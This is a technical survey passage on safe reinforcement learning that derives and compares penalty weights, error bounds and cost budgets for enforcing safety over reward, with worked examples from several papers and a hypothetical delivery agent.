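Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, make this comparison for environments without randomness. The designer lists the unsafe states, such as a robot lying on the ground. Other states are irrecoverable, which means that they are not unsafe themselves but every sequence of actions from them ends in an unsafe state. Their example is a car travelling too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. An action is unsafe if it leads to an unsafe or irrecoverable state, and safe otherwise. An agent that enters an unsafe state stays there for ever and receives −P at every step. (The paper writes C for P.)

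Let H be the longest delay, in steps, between an unsafe action and the unsafe state. At best, an unsafe action earns r_max on each of the H steps before the agent reaches the unsafe state, and −P on every step after that. With discounting, the total is at most

[ r_max·(1 − γ^H) − P·γ^H ] / (1 − γ)

After a safe action, the agent can stay out of unsafe states for ever, and even the worst rewards along the way add up to r_min/(1 − γ). The safe action is better if the first total is below the second. Multiplying both by 1 − γ and solving for P gives

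P > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max

The results for rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99 are:

| Longest delay H | Penalty per step, P | Equivalent one-off penalty, P/(1 − γ) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 10.6 |
| 100 | 1.7 | 173 |
| 1,000 | 23,000 | 2.3 million |

The penalty has to grow with H because the agent discounts it by γ^H when it makes the decision. At γ = 0.99 and H = 1,000, one unit of penalty counts for about 0.00004.

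The last column gives the weight w if the safety cost is one discounted unit for the first violation. This weight matters because much software ends the run at a violation and applies the penalty only once. Thomas and colleagues' implementation allows for this by assigning every unsafe state a value of −P/(1 − γ). If a designer with H = 10 applied a penalty of 0.11 once and ended the run, an unsafe action could still be worth about 9.5, while a safe one might be worth nothing. By the same formula, a one-off penalty of 1,000 covers delays of up to 238 steps if the rewards and discount factor are unchanged.

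From a safe starting state, an agent whose penalty weight is above the threshold never violates the rule. Its penalty is zero, so it maximises reward among the safe policies, as strict priority requires. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics, known limits on the reward, absorbing unsafe states and a finite H. It does not cover the delivery agent, because every route has some chance of a violation.

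In an appendix, Thomas and colleagues outline an extension to random environments. They call an action p-safe if the best later behaviour keeps the chance of ever reaching an unsafe state below p, and they assume that any other action leads to an unsafe state within H steps with probability at least q. The resulting bound on P has qγ^H − p in its denominator, which must be positive for the argument to work. For rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99, H = 10 and p = 0.01, the bound is about 1.2 at q = 0.5 and 121 at q = 0.02. At q = 0.011, the denominator is negative, so the argument doesn't yield a penalty. They also remark that q can never exceed p, which would make the denominator negative in every case. This seems too strong, since q can exceed p if no action has a risk just above p. In a random environment, then, the penalty again depends on a gap in risk. Thomas and colleagues left experiments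 on random systems for later.

Thomas and colleagues tested Safe Model-Based Policy Optimization (SMBPO) on four robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator. The hopper, ant and humanoid had to move forward without falling over, and the half-cheetah had to run without its head touching the ground. SMBPO learns a model of the robot's dynamics and uses it to simulate ten steps ahead. After each episode, it recalculates P from the formula, using the lowest and highest rewards observed so far. The researchers compared SMBPO with six alternatives, averaging five runs of each. Two were the same algorithm without the penalty, one with a bonus for staying upright. The other four were safe-learning methods that do not learn a model.

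SMBPO earned similar or higher reward than the model-free safety methods, with far fewer violations. The paper plots these results but gives no totals. The learned model may explain part of the advantage, so the comparison with the unpenalised version of SMBPO shows the penalty's effect more clearly. That version learned about as quickly but committed more violations. When Thomas and colleagues fixed P by hand, larger values reduced violations and slowed gains in reward.

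They tried H = 5 and H = 10 and kept 10 because it worked slightly better, but they did not measure the true delay. If a robot's real delay were 100 steps, a penalty calculated for 10 would be too small by a factor of 16. It is reasonable to calculate H from the physics, for example from the time a vehicle takes to stop at its top speed, and round up.

In *Safety Optimized Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Policy Optimization*, Honari, Ghafarian Tamizi and Najjaran (2024) applied the same formula to seven simulated robot tasks, again with H = 10. One of their baselines used this penalty as its only safety measure. Their own algorithm also adjusts each reward according to a learned estimate of the chance of failure. They report fewer violations than six alternatives, including the penalty-only baseline, with higher or competitive reward. The formula did not remove the need for tuning,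 because they still had to tune how much risk their algorithm accepts for each task. *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation* (2025) adapts the delay argument to learning from recorded data, using it to cap the estimated value of unsafe or unfamiliar actions.

### Using the value of safe behaviour

The delay bound assumes that safe behaviour may earn the worst possible reward for ever. Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Value Functions*, replace this assumption with the value that the best safe behaviour achieves. Their penalty applies once, at failure. Let T be the longest time between entering an irrecoverable state and failing. In discrete time, every weight above the following threshold is exact:

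[ r_u·(1 − γ^(T+1))/(1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in)/γ − V_safe ] / γ^T

Here r_u is the highest reward available once failure is unavoidable, r_out is the highest reward for a step that makes failure unavoidable, and r_in is the lowest reward for a step that keeps failure avoidable. V_safe is the value of the best safe behaviour from the least favourable state in which failure is still avoidable.

With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a delay equivalent to H = 100, the threshold is 174 if V_safe is zero, which is almost the same as the delay bound. If the best safe behaviour always earns at least half the maximum reward on average, V_safe is 50 and the threshold falls to 39. A designer who already has a safe controller can use its value in place of V_safe, since the best safe behaviour is worth at least as much.

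The theorem requires deterministic dynamics and a finite T. It covers absorbing failures directly, and it covers failures from which the agent can continue if the penalty is larger. In a smooth model of a balanced pole, a pole just past the point of no return starts to fall very slowly, and the delay before failure has no upper bound, so no finite T exists. Massiani and colleagues point out that smooth models often have this property, even when real failures happen within a bounded time. They also show that the guarantee does not extend to budgets that permit some risk, because a penalty can leave policies within the budget tied with policies that exceed it, as happened to the delivery agent at a weight of 100.

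Massiani and colleagues illustrate the threshold with a robot on a shelf. The robot loses one unit of reward per unit of time while it drives to a safe resting place at one end, and gains one unit per unit of time while it falls off the other. If the shelf takes 5 units of time to cross and the discounting horizon is 1, the threshold is 4.4 for a fall lasting 1 unit of time and 295 for a fall lasting 5. The formula is tight here, so no smaller penalty would work. The fall time matters so much because the robot is penalised only when it hits the floor. Massiani and colleagues conclude that if one doomed state leads to another, it is better to penalise the earlier one. Here, penalising the robot at the edge of the shelf would avoid the delay.

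Lengthening the discounting horizon can lower or raise the threshold. With a fall time of 1, lengthening the horizon from 0.2 to 1 cuts the threshold from 59 to 4.4. Lengthening it further to 10 raises the threshold to 5.4, because the robot then gives more weight to the cost of driving to its resting place.

In another example, a simulated satellite has to stay between a crash and the edge of radio range, using a thruster that pushes it in or out. Massiani and colleagues divided its distance and speed into a grid of 401 by 301 states and computed the optimal behaviour directly, with γ = 0.6 and no learning agent. The required penalty depended heavily on how they wrote the reward:

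| Reward for the satellite | Penalty required |
|---|---|
| 1 at the target orbit, 0 elsewhere | any positive number |
| 1 at any distance close to the target, whatever the speed | 111 |
| −1 at high speed, minus a charge for thrust | 136 |

A satellite earns the reward of 1 near the target distance even when it is passing through too fast to recover, so the penalty has to outweigh what the satellite earns on its way to failure. This suggests checking, before calculating any weight, whether the agent can earn reward after failure has become unavoidable. Removing such rewards may help more than increasing the penalty. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is still enough when a neural network represents the policy.

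### Learning the penalty during training

Both formulas require facts about the environment that a designer may not have. In *ROSARL*, Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023) try to find the smallest sufficient penalty and have the agent estimate it as it learns. Their setting has no discounting and allows randomness. Each run ends in a terminal state, and some terminal states are unsafe. A policy counts as safe if it minimises the probability of ending in an unsafe state, even if that minimum is above zero.

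Their "Minmax penalty" depends on two properties of the environment. The diameter is the longest expected time to the end of a run, over all starting states and all policies that are sure to finish. The controllability is the smallest difference that a change of policy makes to the probability of finishing safely, measured for each pair of policies at the state where they differ most. The size of the penalty is

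(r_max − r_min) × diameter / controllability

and the agent receives minus this number on entering an unsafe state, or r_min if that is lower. Nangue Tasse and colleagues prove that any stronger penalty makes every optimal policy safe.

The formula is the range-over-gap bound in another notation. The reward range per step multiplied by the length of the longest run bounds the range of total reward, and the controllability is the gap. Taken literally, the definition of controllability makes it zero, and the penalty infinite, whenever two different policies are equally safe, as Routes 1 and 2 are. Counting only positive differences avoids this. The delivery agent's controllability is then 0.03 and, with a trip counted as one step, the penalty is 300, as before.

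The Minmax penalty is large enough, but a smaller one sometimes works, contrary to the paper's claim that any weaker penalty makes the optimal policy unsafe. Suppose an agent in a one-step problem chooses between a safe exit worth 1 and an unsafe exit, and rewards range from 0 to 1. The diameter and controllability are both 1, so the Minmax penalty is 1. But a penalty of 0.5 is also enough, because the agent prefers 1 to −0.5.

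Randomness can make the controllability very small. In the paper's four-state example, the controllability is 1 − 2p, where p < 1/2 is the chance that an action goes wrong. At p = 0.49 the controllability is 0.02, which makes the penalty 50 times as large as at p = 0, not counting any change in the diameter.

Measuring the diameter or the controllability directly would require knowing how every policy behaves. The learning algorithm instead tracks the highest and lowest state values the agent has estimated so far, V_max and V_min, and sets the penalty to V_max − V_min. If the lowest observed reward is worse than this penalty, the algorithm uses that reward instead. The difference V_max − V_min replaces the reward range times the diameter, and the controllability is in effect set to 1. That is correct for a deterministic environment with a reachable safe goal. In a random environment, Nangue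 Tasse and colleagues rely on feedback. Each accident lowers the value estimates, which can widen the gap between V_max and V_min and raise the penalty.

The delivery problem shows how the feedback can stall. Suppose the penalty replaces the reward on any trip that breaks a rule, as in the algorithm. The value estimates start at 0 and the highest observed reward is 14, so the penalty is about 14. At that penalty, Routes 1 to 4 are worth 4.6, 7.6, 9.8 and 8.4, and the agent chooses Route 3. Only one trip in twenty then breaks a rule, so with a small learning rate the estimated value stays well above zero, V_min hardly changes, and the penalty stays near 14. Route 2 becomes optimal only when the penalty exceeds 87. The algorithm estimates the range of reward but not the gap, which is the quantity the designer didn't know.

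The published tests of the learned penalty are more favourable. Nangue Tasse and colleagues used a small grid world with lava, where the agent slipped with probability 0.25, taking a random action instead of the one it chose. The reward was 1 for reaching the goal and −0.1 for each step. They ran Q-learning, a standard algorithm for small problems, for 10,000 episodes, averaged the results over 70 runs, and compared the learned penalty with fixed penalties from 0 to 5. Small penalties led the agent into the lava and large ones slowed learning, while the learned penalty gave a good balance between safety and learning speed. In further runs with slip probabilities between 0 and 0.5, the agent learned larger penalties as the slip probability rose. It also fell into the lava more often, which it couldn't fully avoid because it started next to the lava.

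The harder test was PointGoal1-Hard, a modified Safety Gym task in which a simulated robot must reach a goal among hazards and any collision ends the episode. One baseline was TRPO, a standard policy-learning algorithm, with a reward of −1 for a collision. The other two were constrained methods with a budget of zero, TRPO-Lagrangian and Constrained Policy Optimization. Over ten runs each, all three baselines reached high rewards with relatively high failure rates. TRPO with the learned penalty failed far less often but earned less reward. In a third task, with one large hazard and five runs per setting, the amount of random slipping made little difference to failures or reward. The results for these tasks are also presented as curves.

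In *An Unreasonably Simple Approach to Safe RL*, Nangue Tasse, Nemecek and colleagues (2026) keep the same rule, using the difference between the highest and lowest value estimates as the penalty. They stress that it works with any base algorithm and adds no settings to tune. They report safe policies in high-dimensional control tasks, which is encouraging evidence for similar environments but doesn't supply the missing gap.

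### Several priority levels

A designer may have more than two priorities. Suppose injuries outrank rule violations, which outrank reward. The designer then has to set the weight on violations before the weight on injuries. For the delivery agent, the smallest positive difference in violation probability between any two routes is 0.03, so a weight of 300 on violations is enough no matter which routes tie on injuries.

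The weight on injuries must then be large enough for any difference in injury probability to outweigh the combined difference in reward and weighted violations. Reward varies by 9 and violations by 0.18, so the combined objective R − 300·C varies by at most 9 + 300 × 0.18 = 63. If the smallest positive difference in injury probability is 0.001, the weight on injuries must exceed 63/0.001 = 63,000. Without violations as a middle level, it would only have to exceed 9/0.001 = 9,000.

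The ratios between levels multiply. If each level needs 100 times the weight of the level below, three levels need weights of 1, 100 and 10,000, and the top level of five needs a weight of 100 million. A loose bound makes the ratio based on it too large, and these errors also multiply. If every bound is three times too large, the top weight of five levels is 81 times too large.

### Limits of 32-bit arithmetic

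Computers add these weighted terms with limited precision. Most reinforcement-learning software uses 32-bit floating-point numbers, which hold 24 significant binary digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. Near 100 million the gap is 8, so smaller differences in reward can disappear when the terms are added.

Suppose that the top level has a weight of 100 million and that every route incurs one unit of its cost. The totals for rewards of 5, 8 and 11 should be −99,999,995, −99,999,992 and −99,999,989. A 32-bit floating-point number stores all three as −99,999,992, so the agent can't use reward to choose between these routes, even if the weight enforces the priority exactly in theory.

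As a rough rule, the largest total divided by the smallest difference that matters should stay well below 2²⁴, or about 17 million. Four levels at a ratio of 100 meet this limit if the smallest difference that matters is one unit of reward, but not if it is a hundredth of a unit. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in neural-network training, consecutive representable values just above 1,024 are 8 apart.

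Rounding does the most damage when C_min is above zero, because even the best policies then have a large penalty in their totals. Using 64-bit numbers reduces the spacing between representable values near 100 million to about 0.000000015. Another remedy is to store the cost and reward estimates separately and apply the weight to the difference in cost between two policies. Policies with the same stored cost then differ only in reward, however large the weight is. Neither remedy helps a neural network that predicts a single combined value, because its prediction errors are usually much larger than the rounding errors. For example, an error of 0.1 per cent in a value of −20,000 is 20.

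### A proven weight or an estimated one

Experimenters often choose the weight by hand. For example, *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares its method with penalty baselines at weights of 1 and 1,000. On its quadrotor task, it starts the penalty baseline from a policy that can already follow a path, to avoid poor early exploration.

For the delivery agent, the proven bound is 300 and the learned penalty is about 14. In theory, setting the weight too high is less serious than setting it too low. A weight of 300 leads to the same route as a weight of 101, whereas the learned penalty leads to a route with two and a half times the minimum cost. This favours the proven weight as long as the computer can represent it and the agent can learn with it. Large weights can slow or destabilise training, so a bound of 300 may be usable where a bound of 2.3 million is not.

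If the bound is impractical, a designer can often change the problem instead of giving up the proof. One option is to shorten the delay by penalising an earlier event. If a delivery vehicle incurs the penalty as soon as it can no longer stop in time, H falls to a single step, though someone then has to define that moment correctly. A higher discount factor also helps when delays are long. At H = 1,000, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 reduces the one-off penalty from 2.3 million to about 1,700. However, a higher γ also makes the agent value distant rewards more, so a different safe policy may become the best one.

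If no proven weight is practical, the designer has to estimate one and accept that it may be too small. The designer can get the reward range from value estimates, but needs knowledge of the environment to estimate the gap. For the delivery agent, if differences below 0.01 in violation probability do not matter, the designer can divide the reward range of 9 by 0.01 to get a weight of 900. The optimal policy's excess cost then cannot exceed 0.01, even if the true gap is smaller.

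## Bounding the error that a finite weight leaves

For any weight and any set of policies, the excess cost is at most the reward range divided by the weight. The bound can also allow for training that stops short of the optimum.

### A bound that needs no convexity

Suppose training returns a policy π whose penalised value is within ε of the best available. The lexicographic optimum is one of the available policies, so π scores at most ε less than it does:

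R(π) − w·C(π) ≥ R_L − w·C_min − ε

Rearranging gives

w·(C(π) − C_min) ≤ R(π) − R_L + ε

The gain in reward on the right is at most R_max − R_min, so

excess cost ≤ (R_max − R_min + ε) / w

The excess cost cannot be negative, so the same inequality also gives R(π) ≥ R_L − ε. A perfect optimiser, with ε = 0, therefore earns at least R_L, and any error that the weight leaves is extra cost.

For the delivery agent at a weight of 90, the bound is 9/90 = 0.1, and the true excess is 0.03. The bound shrinks smoothly as the weight grows, whereas the true excess drops to zero once the weight passes 100. Above the threshold K a sharper bound is available. No policy gains more than K units of reward per unit of excess cost, so

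excess cost ≤ ε / (w − K)

At a weight of 300 with ε = 0.6, the first bound is 0.032 and the second is 0.003. The second bound is tight, because an agent that takes Route 3 on one trip in ten and Route 2 otherwise is within 0.6 of the best penalised value and has an excess of exactly 0.003. The reward bound is also tight, because an agent that takes Route 1 on one trip in five and Route 2 otherwise loses 0.6 of reward and saves no cost.

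A designer who doesn't know C_min can compare π with any reference policy σ, such as a hand-built controller:

C(π) ≤ C(σ) + (R(π) − R(σ) + ε) / w

If the controller takes Route 1 and the trained agent earns 8 at a weight of 300 with no optimiser error, the agent's cost is at most 0.02 + 3/300 = 0.03.

### When the optimiser's error grows with the weight

The error ε usually grows with w, because it is an error in the penalised value, which includes w·C. These bounds therefore favour heavy weights less than they seem to. *Penalty-based Methods for Simple Bilevel Optimization under Hölderian Error Bounds* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for this growth. It studies the two-stage problem of Friedlander and Tseng under the name simple bilevel optimisation, which its appendix notes is also known as lexicographic optimisation.

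For smooth convex problems, Chen and colleagues use an accelerated gradient method. After N steps its error is at most

2·(L_R + w·L_C)·D² / (N + 1)²

where D bounds the distance from the starting point to the optimum, and L_R and L_C limit how quickly the slopes of the reward and cost can change. For a fixed number of steps, this has the form a + b·w. Substituting it for ε gives

excess cost ≤ (R_max − R_min + a)/w + b

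reward shortfall ≤ a + b·w

As w grows, the first bound levels off at b and the second increases without limit. With the delivery agent's reward range of 9, and with a = 0.1 and b = 0.002 chosen for illustration, the bounds are:

| Weight | Optimiser error ε | Bound on excess cost | Bound on reward shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | 0.093 | 0.3 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 0.011 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 20.1 | 0.0029 | 20.1 |
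| 100,000 | 200.1 | 0.0021 | 200.1 |

The worst route earns only 3 less than R_L, so above a weight of 1,450 the last column says nothing useful.

The earlier vehicle, with a reward of x and a cost of x²/2 at speed x, shows that tighter algebra would not remove the floor at b. Driving at x instead of the best speed, 1/w, lowers the penalised value by (w/2)·(x − 1/w)². If the optimiser's error is 0.002·w, the final speed can be as high as 1/w + 0.063. The excess cost can then be 0.002 or slightly more, however large w is.

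More computation can keep ε fixed as the weight rises. By the formula above, a weight 100 times as large needs about ten times as many steps. For non-smooth functions, Chen and colleagues use a slower subgradient method whose step count grows with the square of the weight, so the same increase needs about 10,000 times as many steps.

A similar problem arises when a computer solves a control problem on a grid. In *Penalty-Uniform Localization for State-Constrained Policy Iteration*, Kim, Jang and Kim (2026) analyse a numerical scheme that adds a small random motion to the system, which can carry it out of the allowed region even when the controls steer inwards. Their bound on the resulting penalty is proportional to the weight times the grid spacing, so if the weight is ten times larger, the grid must be ten times finer to keep the same bound.

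### Faster rates from the shape of the cost

The general bound allows the excess to shrink only as 1/w. Chen and colleagues prove faster rates using a Hölderian error bound, a condition on how quickly cost rises away from its minimum. For some exponent α ≥ 1 and constant ρ, every choice must satisfy

(distance to the nearest minimum-cost choice)^α ≤ ρ × excess cost

An exponent of α = 1 gives the weak sharp minimum that makes a finite weight exact. With α = 2, the safety cost may start flat near its minimum but must then rise at least as fast as a parabola. Larger exponents allow flatter minima. Chen and colleagues list an exponent of 1 for the maximum of several linear functions, and 2 for least-squares and logistic losses.

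For lexicographic linear programs, which always have an exponent of 1, *Complexity of Bilevel Linear and Bilevel Pricing Problems* (2025) adds that one can construct exact weights whose number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the problem data. These weights can still be enormous, but they work for every right-hand side of the constraints. In the linear program for an MDP, the right-hand side contains the distribution over starting states, so the same weight can be used for any starting distribution.

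When α > 1, there is usually no exact weight, and the question becomes how much weight a given accuracy requires. Suppose the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance. Moving a distance z from the minimum-cost set gains at most L·z of reward and adds at least (w/ρ)·z^α to the penalty. The largest possible net gain is ε when the weight is

w* = ρ·L^α·(α − 1)^(α−1)·α^(−α)·ε^(1−α)

The lexicographic optimum is therefore within ε of the best penalised value at any weight of w* or more. Since w* scales as ε^(1−α), reducing ε tenfold multiplies w* by 10 if α = 2 and by 100 if α = 3.

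To limit the excess cost, the designer needs a weight above w*. At weight w, the policy π scores at most ε less than the lexicographic optimum. At weight w*, the lexicographic optimum scores at most ε less than π. Adding the two inequalities cancels the rewards and leaves

excess cost ≤ 2ε / (w − w*)

The speed example has α = 2, ρ = 2 and L = 1, so w* = 1/(2ε). This matches a direct calculation, since the best penalised value is 1/(2w) and parking scores zero. The best speed, 1/w, leaves an excess cost of 1/(2w²), which is 0.005 at a weight of 10 and 0.00005 at a weight of 100. With a top speed of 1, the general bound is looser, giving 0.1 and 0.01 at those weights.

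That rate assumes perfect optimisation. With an optimisation error of 0.01 at a weight of 100, the vehicle's speed could be 0.024 instead of 0.01, and its excess cost could be 0.00029, nearly six times as large as with no error. The formula gives an upper bound of 0.0004.

For a perfectly optimised policy, the excess shrinks at least as fast as w^(−α/(α−1)). The exponent is −2 for α = 2 and −4/3 for α = 4, and approaches the general bound's −1 as the minimum gets flatter. Friedlander and Tseng show that the distance to the minimum-cost set shrinks more slowly, as w^(−1/(α−1)). If the vehicle's cost were x⁴/4, a weight of 1,000 would leave an excess of 0.000025, but the vehicle would still move at a speed of 0.1. With the original cost, its speed would be 0.001.

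Friedlander and Tseng note that their result extends readily to nonconvex functions, and that some exponent always exists if the cost is analytic (locally equal to a power series) and the set of choices is bounded. Chen and colleagues allow a nonconvex reward but still assume a convex cost. In practice, nobody is likely to know α or ρ for a neural policy. The two-junction network described earlier is simple enough to calculate, with α = 2 and an excess of 1/w².

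Unexpectedly high reward can be a sign of excess cost. Chen and colleagues tested their methods on a logistic regression in which the first priority was to fit the data and the second was to keep the coefficients small. Several rival methods found smaller coefficients, but only because they fitted the data less accurately. Similarly, in the speed example, a weight of 100 leads to an excess cost of 0.00005 and 0.01 more reward than strict priority permits.

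### Linear, hinge and quadratic penalties

If a designer has a budget d, the penalty can apply to all cost or only to the overrun, v = max(0, C(π) − d). For the delivery agent with a budget of 0.03, the best mixture of routes has these expected costs:

| Penalty | Light | Heavier | Heaviest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, w·C | 0.05 (w = 90) | 0.02 (w = 110) | 0.02 (w = 1,000) |
| Hinge, κ·v | 0.05 (κ = 90) | 0.03 (κ = 110) | 0.03 (κ = 1,000) |
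| Quadratic, β·v² | 0.05 (β = 1,000) | 0.035 (β = 10,000) | 0.0305 (β = 100,000) |

As before, a heavy linear penalty reduces the cost to its minimum, while a hinge penalty reduces it only to the budget. As β rises, the quadratic penalty brings the cost closer to the budget but always leaves some overrun.

Some overrun is left because the squared penalty is flat at the edge of the budget. This happens whenever the constraint binds, meaning that relaxing it would allow more reward. Here, each unit of overrun gains 100 units of reward, the multiplier λ*, and the best overrun is where this gain and the penalty β·v² grow at the same rate:

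2·β·v = λ*, so v = λ*/(2β)

Multiplying the weight by ten reduces the overrun to a tenth. This argument depends on the agent being able to exceed the budget by arbitrarily small amounts, as it can by mixing routes. If it had to commit to one route, any β above 7,500 would make it choose Route 2.

The same problem arises if a designer who wants strict priority squares the excess cost. With d = 0.02 and β = 10,000, the agent's cost is 0.025, although a weight of 101 on the unsquared excess would reduce it to 0.02.

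The quadratic penalty suits gradient methods because it has no corner. Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, use one to train agents that explore as widely as possible within a constraint. For finite MDPs, they prove that the final policy is within ε of the best exploration value and exceeds the constraint by at most ε on average over the randomness of training. Their proof requires only that some policy satisfies the constraint, even if it has no slack, so the budget could equal C_min. They find the hinge easier to analyse for problems that are already non-smooth.

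A multiplier can remove the overrun that the quadratic penalty leaves. *CSPO* (Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon, 2026) combines an adjustable multiplier with a squared penalty on overruns, and shows that the solutions satisfy the same first-order optimality conditions as those of the original constrained problem. For the delivery agent, a multiplier of 100 cancels the reward gained from a small overrun, so even a light squared penalty makes the overrun a net loss.

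Hinge penalties also work for constraints other than safety budgets. *Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies them to conditions that estimated values must satisfy, and proves that finite weights recover the constrained solution. The proof covers values stored in a table, and the analysis of the paper's practical algorithm does not rely on this proof.

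### What a small average excess can hide

All these bounds limit the average cost. Suppose the minimum cost is zero and two policies each have an expected cost of 0.01 per trip. Any bound that allows one also allows the other, even if one causes a severe accident on one trip in 10,000 and the other drifts slightly over a lane marking on every trip.

| | Rare and severe | Frequent and trivial |
|---|---|---|
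| Trips with a violation | 1 in 10,000 | all |
| Cost of each violation | 100 | 0.01 |
| Expected cost per trip | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of trips | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average squared cost per trip | 1 | 0.0001 |

Over a million trips, the first policy causes about 100 severe accidents and the second causes none. Linear, hinge and quadratic penalties on C(π) can't distinguish them, because both have the same C(π). If the cost of each trip were squared before averaging, the two averages would differ by a factor of 10,000.

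The worst-1% row is an example of conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over a chosen worst fraction of runs. *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a penalty from Jiang and colleagues (2024) that applies to each run separately. When a run exceeds its limit, the agent loses reward in proportion to all the cost accumulated so far, so a worse run gets a larger penalty. According to Jiang and colleagues, this allows constraints on either expected cost or CVaR. The drawback is that the whole penalty arrives in one step, and the agent's value estimates have to reproduce that jump.

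An average over trips can also hide what happens in rare situations. At the level crossing that the agent reaches on one trip in 10,000, an excess of 0.0001 lets it break the rule every time. A total over time can likewise hide what happens at particular moments within a run. Kim and colleagues penalise distance outside the allowed region, added up over time, and point out that a finite penalty still permits excursions. Ignoring discounting, going one metre outside for a hundredth of a second incurs the same penalty as going one centimetre outside for a second.

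When C_min is zero, bounding the expected cost also limits severe harm to some extent, because the probability that a trip costs s or more is at most the expected cost divided by s. An expected cost of at most 0.0001 therefore keeps accidents of cost 100 or more to at most one in a million trips. With a reward range of 9 and no optimiser error, a weight of 90,000 guarantees an expected cost that low.

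When C_min is above zero, even an excess of zero does not rule out severe violations, because one severe violation can have the same expected cost as many trivial ones. Strict priority treats a policy that causes the severe violation as tied with one that causes the trivial ones, and chooses whichever earns more reward. A designer who objects to this has to change the cost itself, either by assigning severe violations a higher cost or by giving them their own priority level.

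## Setting the cost budget

A budget of C_min + τ limits excess cost to τ whatever the rewards are, whereas a penalty weight limits it only indirectly, to an amount that depends on the reward range. To set the budget, the designer needs an estimate of C_min, which they can get by first training the agent to minimise cost alone.

### Two stages of optimisation

The procedure is:

1. Ignore reward, minimise C(π), and record the lowest cost found, C₁.
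2. Maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ C₁ + τ.

Miura, Wray and Zilberstein apply the two-stage method to planning problems in which an agent must reach a goal, in *Heuristic Search for SSPs with Lexicographic Preferences over Multiple Costs*, and credit the method to Pineda, Wray and Zilberstein (2015). If there are more than two priorities, each stage's optimal cost plus a slack becomes a limit on that cost in all later stages. If C₁ is the true cost of the first-stage policy, that policy meets the two-stage budget, so a solution always exists, which is not guaranteed when the budget is fixed in advance.

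This guarantee can fail if the estimate of C₁ is too low. Miura and colleagues' first-stage search algorithms approach the minimum from below and stop within a small error ε of it, so the second stage may be unable to use the last ε of the slack. With no slack, the same error would leave the second stage without a solution.

Stopping the first stage early loosens the budget. Suppose it ends with a delivery policy that takes Route 3 on one trip in ten, at a cost of 0.023. With a slack τ of 0.001, the budget is 0.024, and the second stage takes Route 3 on about 13 trips in 100. The excess cost can be as large as τ plus the first stage's training error, and the second stage will reach that limit if doing so earns reward.

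Commercial optimisation software offers the same procedure. FICO's *Preemptive Goal Programming Using Objective Functions* works through a problem with three goals, in which the first may fall up to 10 per cent short of its optimum and the second may exceed its minimum by up to 4 units. The second goal's minimum is 51.13 and its final value is 55.13, so the third stage uses all 4 units. A percentage slack is unsuitable for a safety cost whose minimum is zero, because any percentage of zero is zero.

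### Budgets for the delivery agent

If the delivery agent can mix routes, its best policy at each budget is as follows:

| Budget d | Best policy | Reward | λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | none | none | none |
| 0.02 | Route 2 | 8 | 100 or more |
| 0.035 | Routes 2 and 3, half the trips each | 9.5 | 100 |
| 0.05 | Route 3 | 11 | 20 to 100 |
| 0.10 | Route 3 on two-thirds of trips, Route 4 on the rest | 12 | 20 |
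| 0.20 | Route 4 | 14 | 0 to 20 |

The multiplier λ* is the extra reward the agent could earn per unit of extra budget. For budgets between 0.02 and 0.05, the agent uses extra budget to replace Route 2 with Route 3, which gains 3 units of reward for 0.03 of cost, so λ* is 100. For budgets between 0.05 and 0.20, it replaces Route 3 with Route 4, which gains 3 units for 0.15, so λ* is 20. At exactly 0.05, where the rate changes, any multiplier from 20 to 100 is valid. At 0.02, the multiplier has no upper limit because no policy has a lower cost.

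An agent that can mix policies uses its whole budget unless it already earns the highest reward available. If its cost is below the budget and some higher-cost policy earns more, the agent can raise its reward by following that policy on a small enough share of trips to stay within the budget. A designer may intend a slack of 0.001 only as an allowance for measurement error, but over a million trips the agent will use it to commit 1,000 extra violations and gain 0.1 units of reward per trip.

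For most budgets, the best policy is a mixture, because few deterministic policies have a cost exactly equal to the budget. But a finite MDP seldom needs much randomness. Its linear program has one equation per state, plus one constraint for the budget. If a linear program has an optimal solution, it has one with no more nonzero variables than constraints. If the agent visits every state, each state must have at least one action with a nonzero variable, which leaves at most one extra nonzero variable. So some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, and only between two actions.

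Miura and colleagues give a minimal example with two paths to a goal. The upper path costs 0 on the first objective and 1 on the second, and the lower path costs 1 on the first and 0 on the second. With a slack of 0.3 on the first objective, the optimal policy takes the lower path with probability 0.3, which gives an expected cost of 0.7 on the second. The only deterministic policy within the limit always takes the upper path, at a cost of 1 on the second objective. Some designers would still prefer it because deterministic policies are easier to interpret. But finding the best deterministic policy is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently, whereas linear programming finds the best randomised policy in polynomial time.

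### Budgets that no policy can meet

If the budget is 0.01, every route exceeds it. Once λ is above 100, Route 2 has the largest Lagrangian value of the four, 8 − 0.01·λ. This value keeps falling as λ rises, so no λ minimises it, and an algorithm that raises λ whenever the agent is over budget will keep raising λ forever.

In theory this does not harm the delivery agent, because once λ passes 100 the agent takes Route 2, the strict-priority solution. The same holds in any finite MDP with a shared discount factor, because λ eventually passes K. In practice, once λ is large enough, rounding errors hide the difference in reward between Routes 1 and 2.

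A designer may want to use the multiplier to detect a budget that the agent cannot meet. In *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)*, Fischer, Steiner and colleagues (2023) train a highway-driving agent with a network that gives each state its own multiplier. A multiplier of zero means the constraint has no effect in that state, a positive finite one means the agent is at the limit, and an infinite one means the agent cannot satisfy the constraint. They treat any multiplier above a preset threshold as infinite.

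Such a threshold can raise false alarms. When better measurement put Route 1's cost at 0.0199, K rose to 30,000. A budget of 0.0199 is then feasible, but its smallest valid multiplier is 30,000, which a threshold of 1,000 would treat as infinite.

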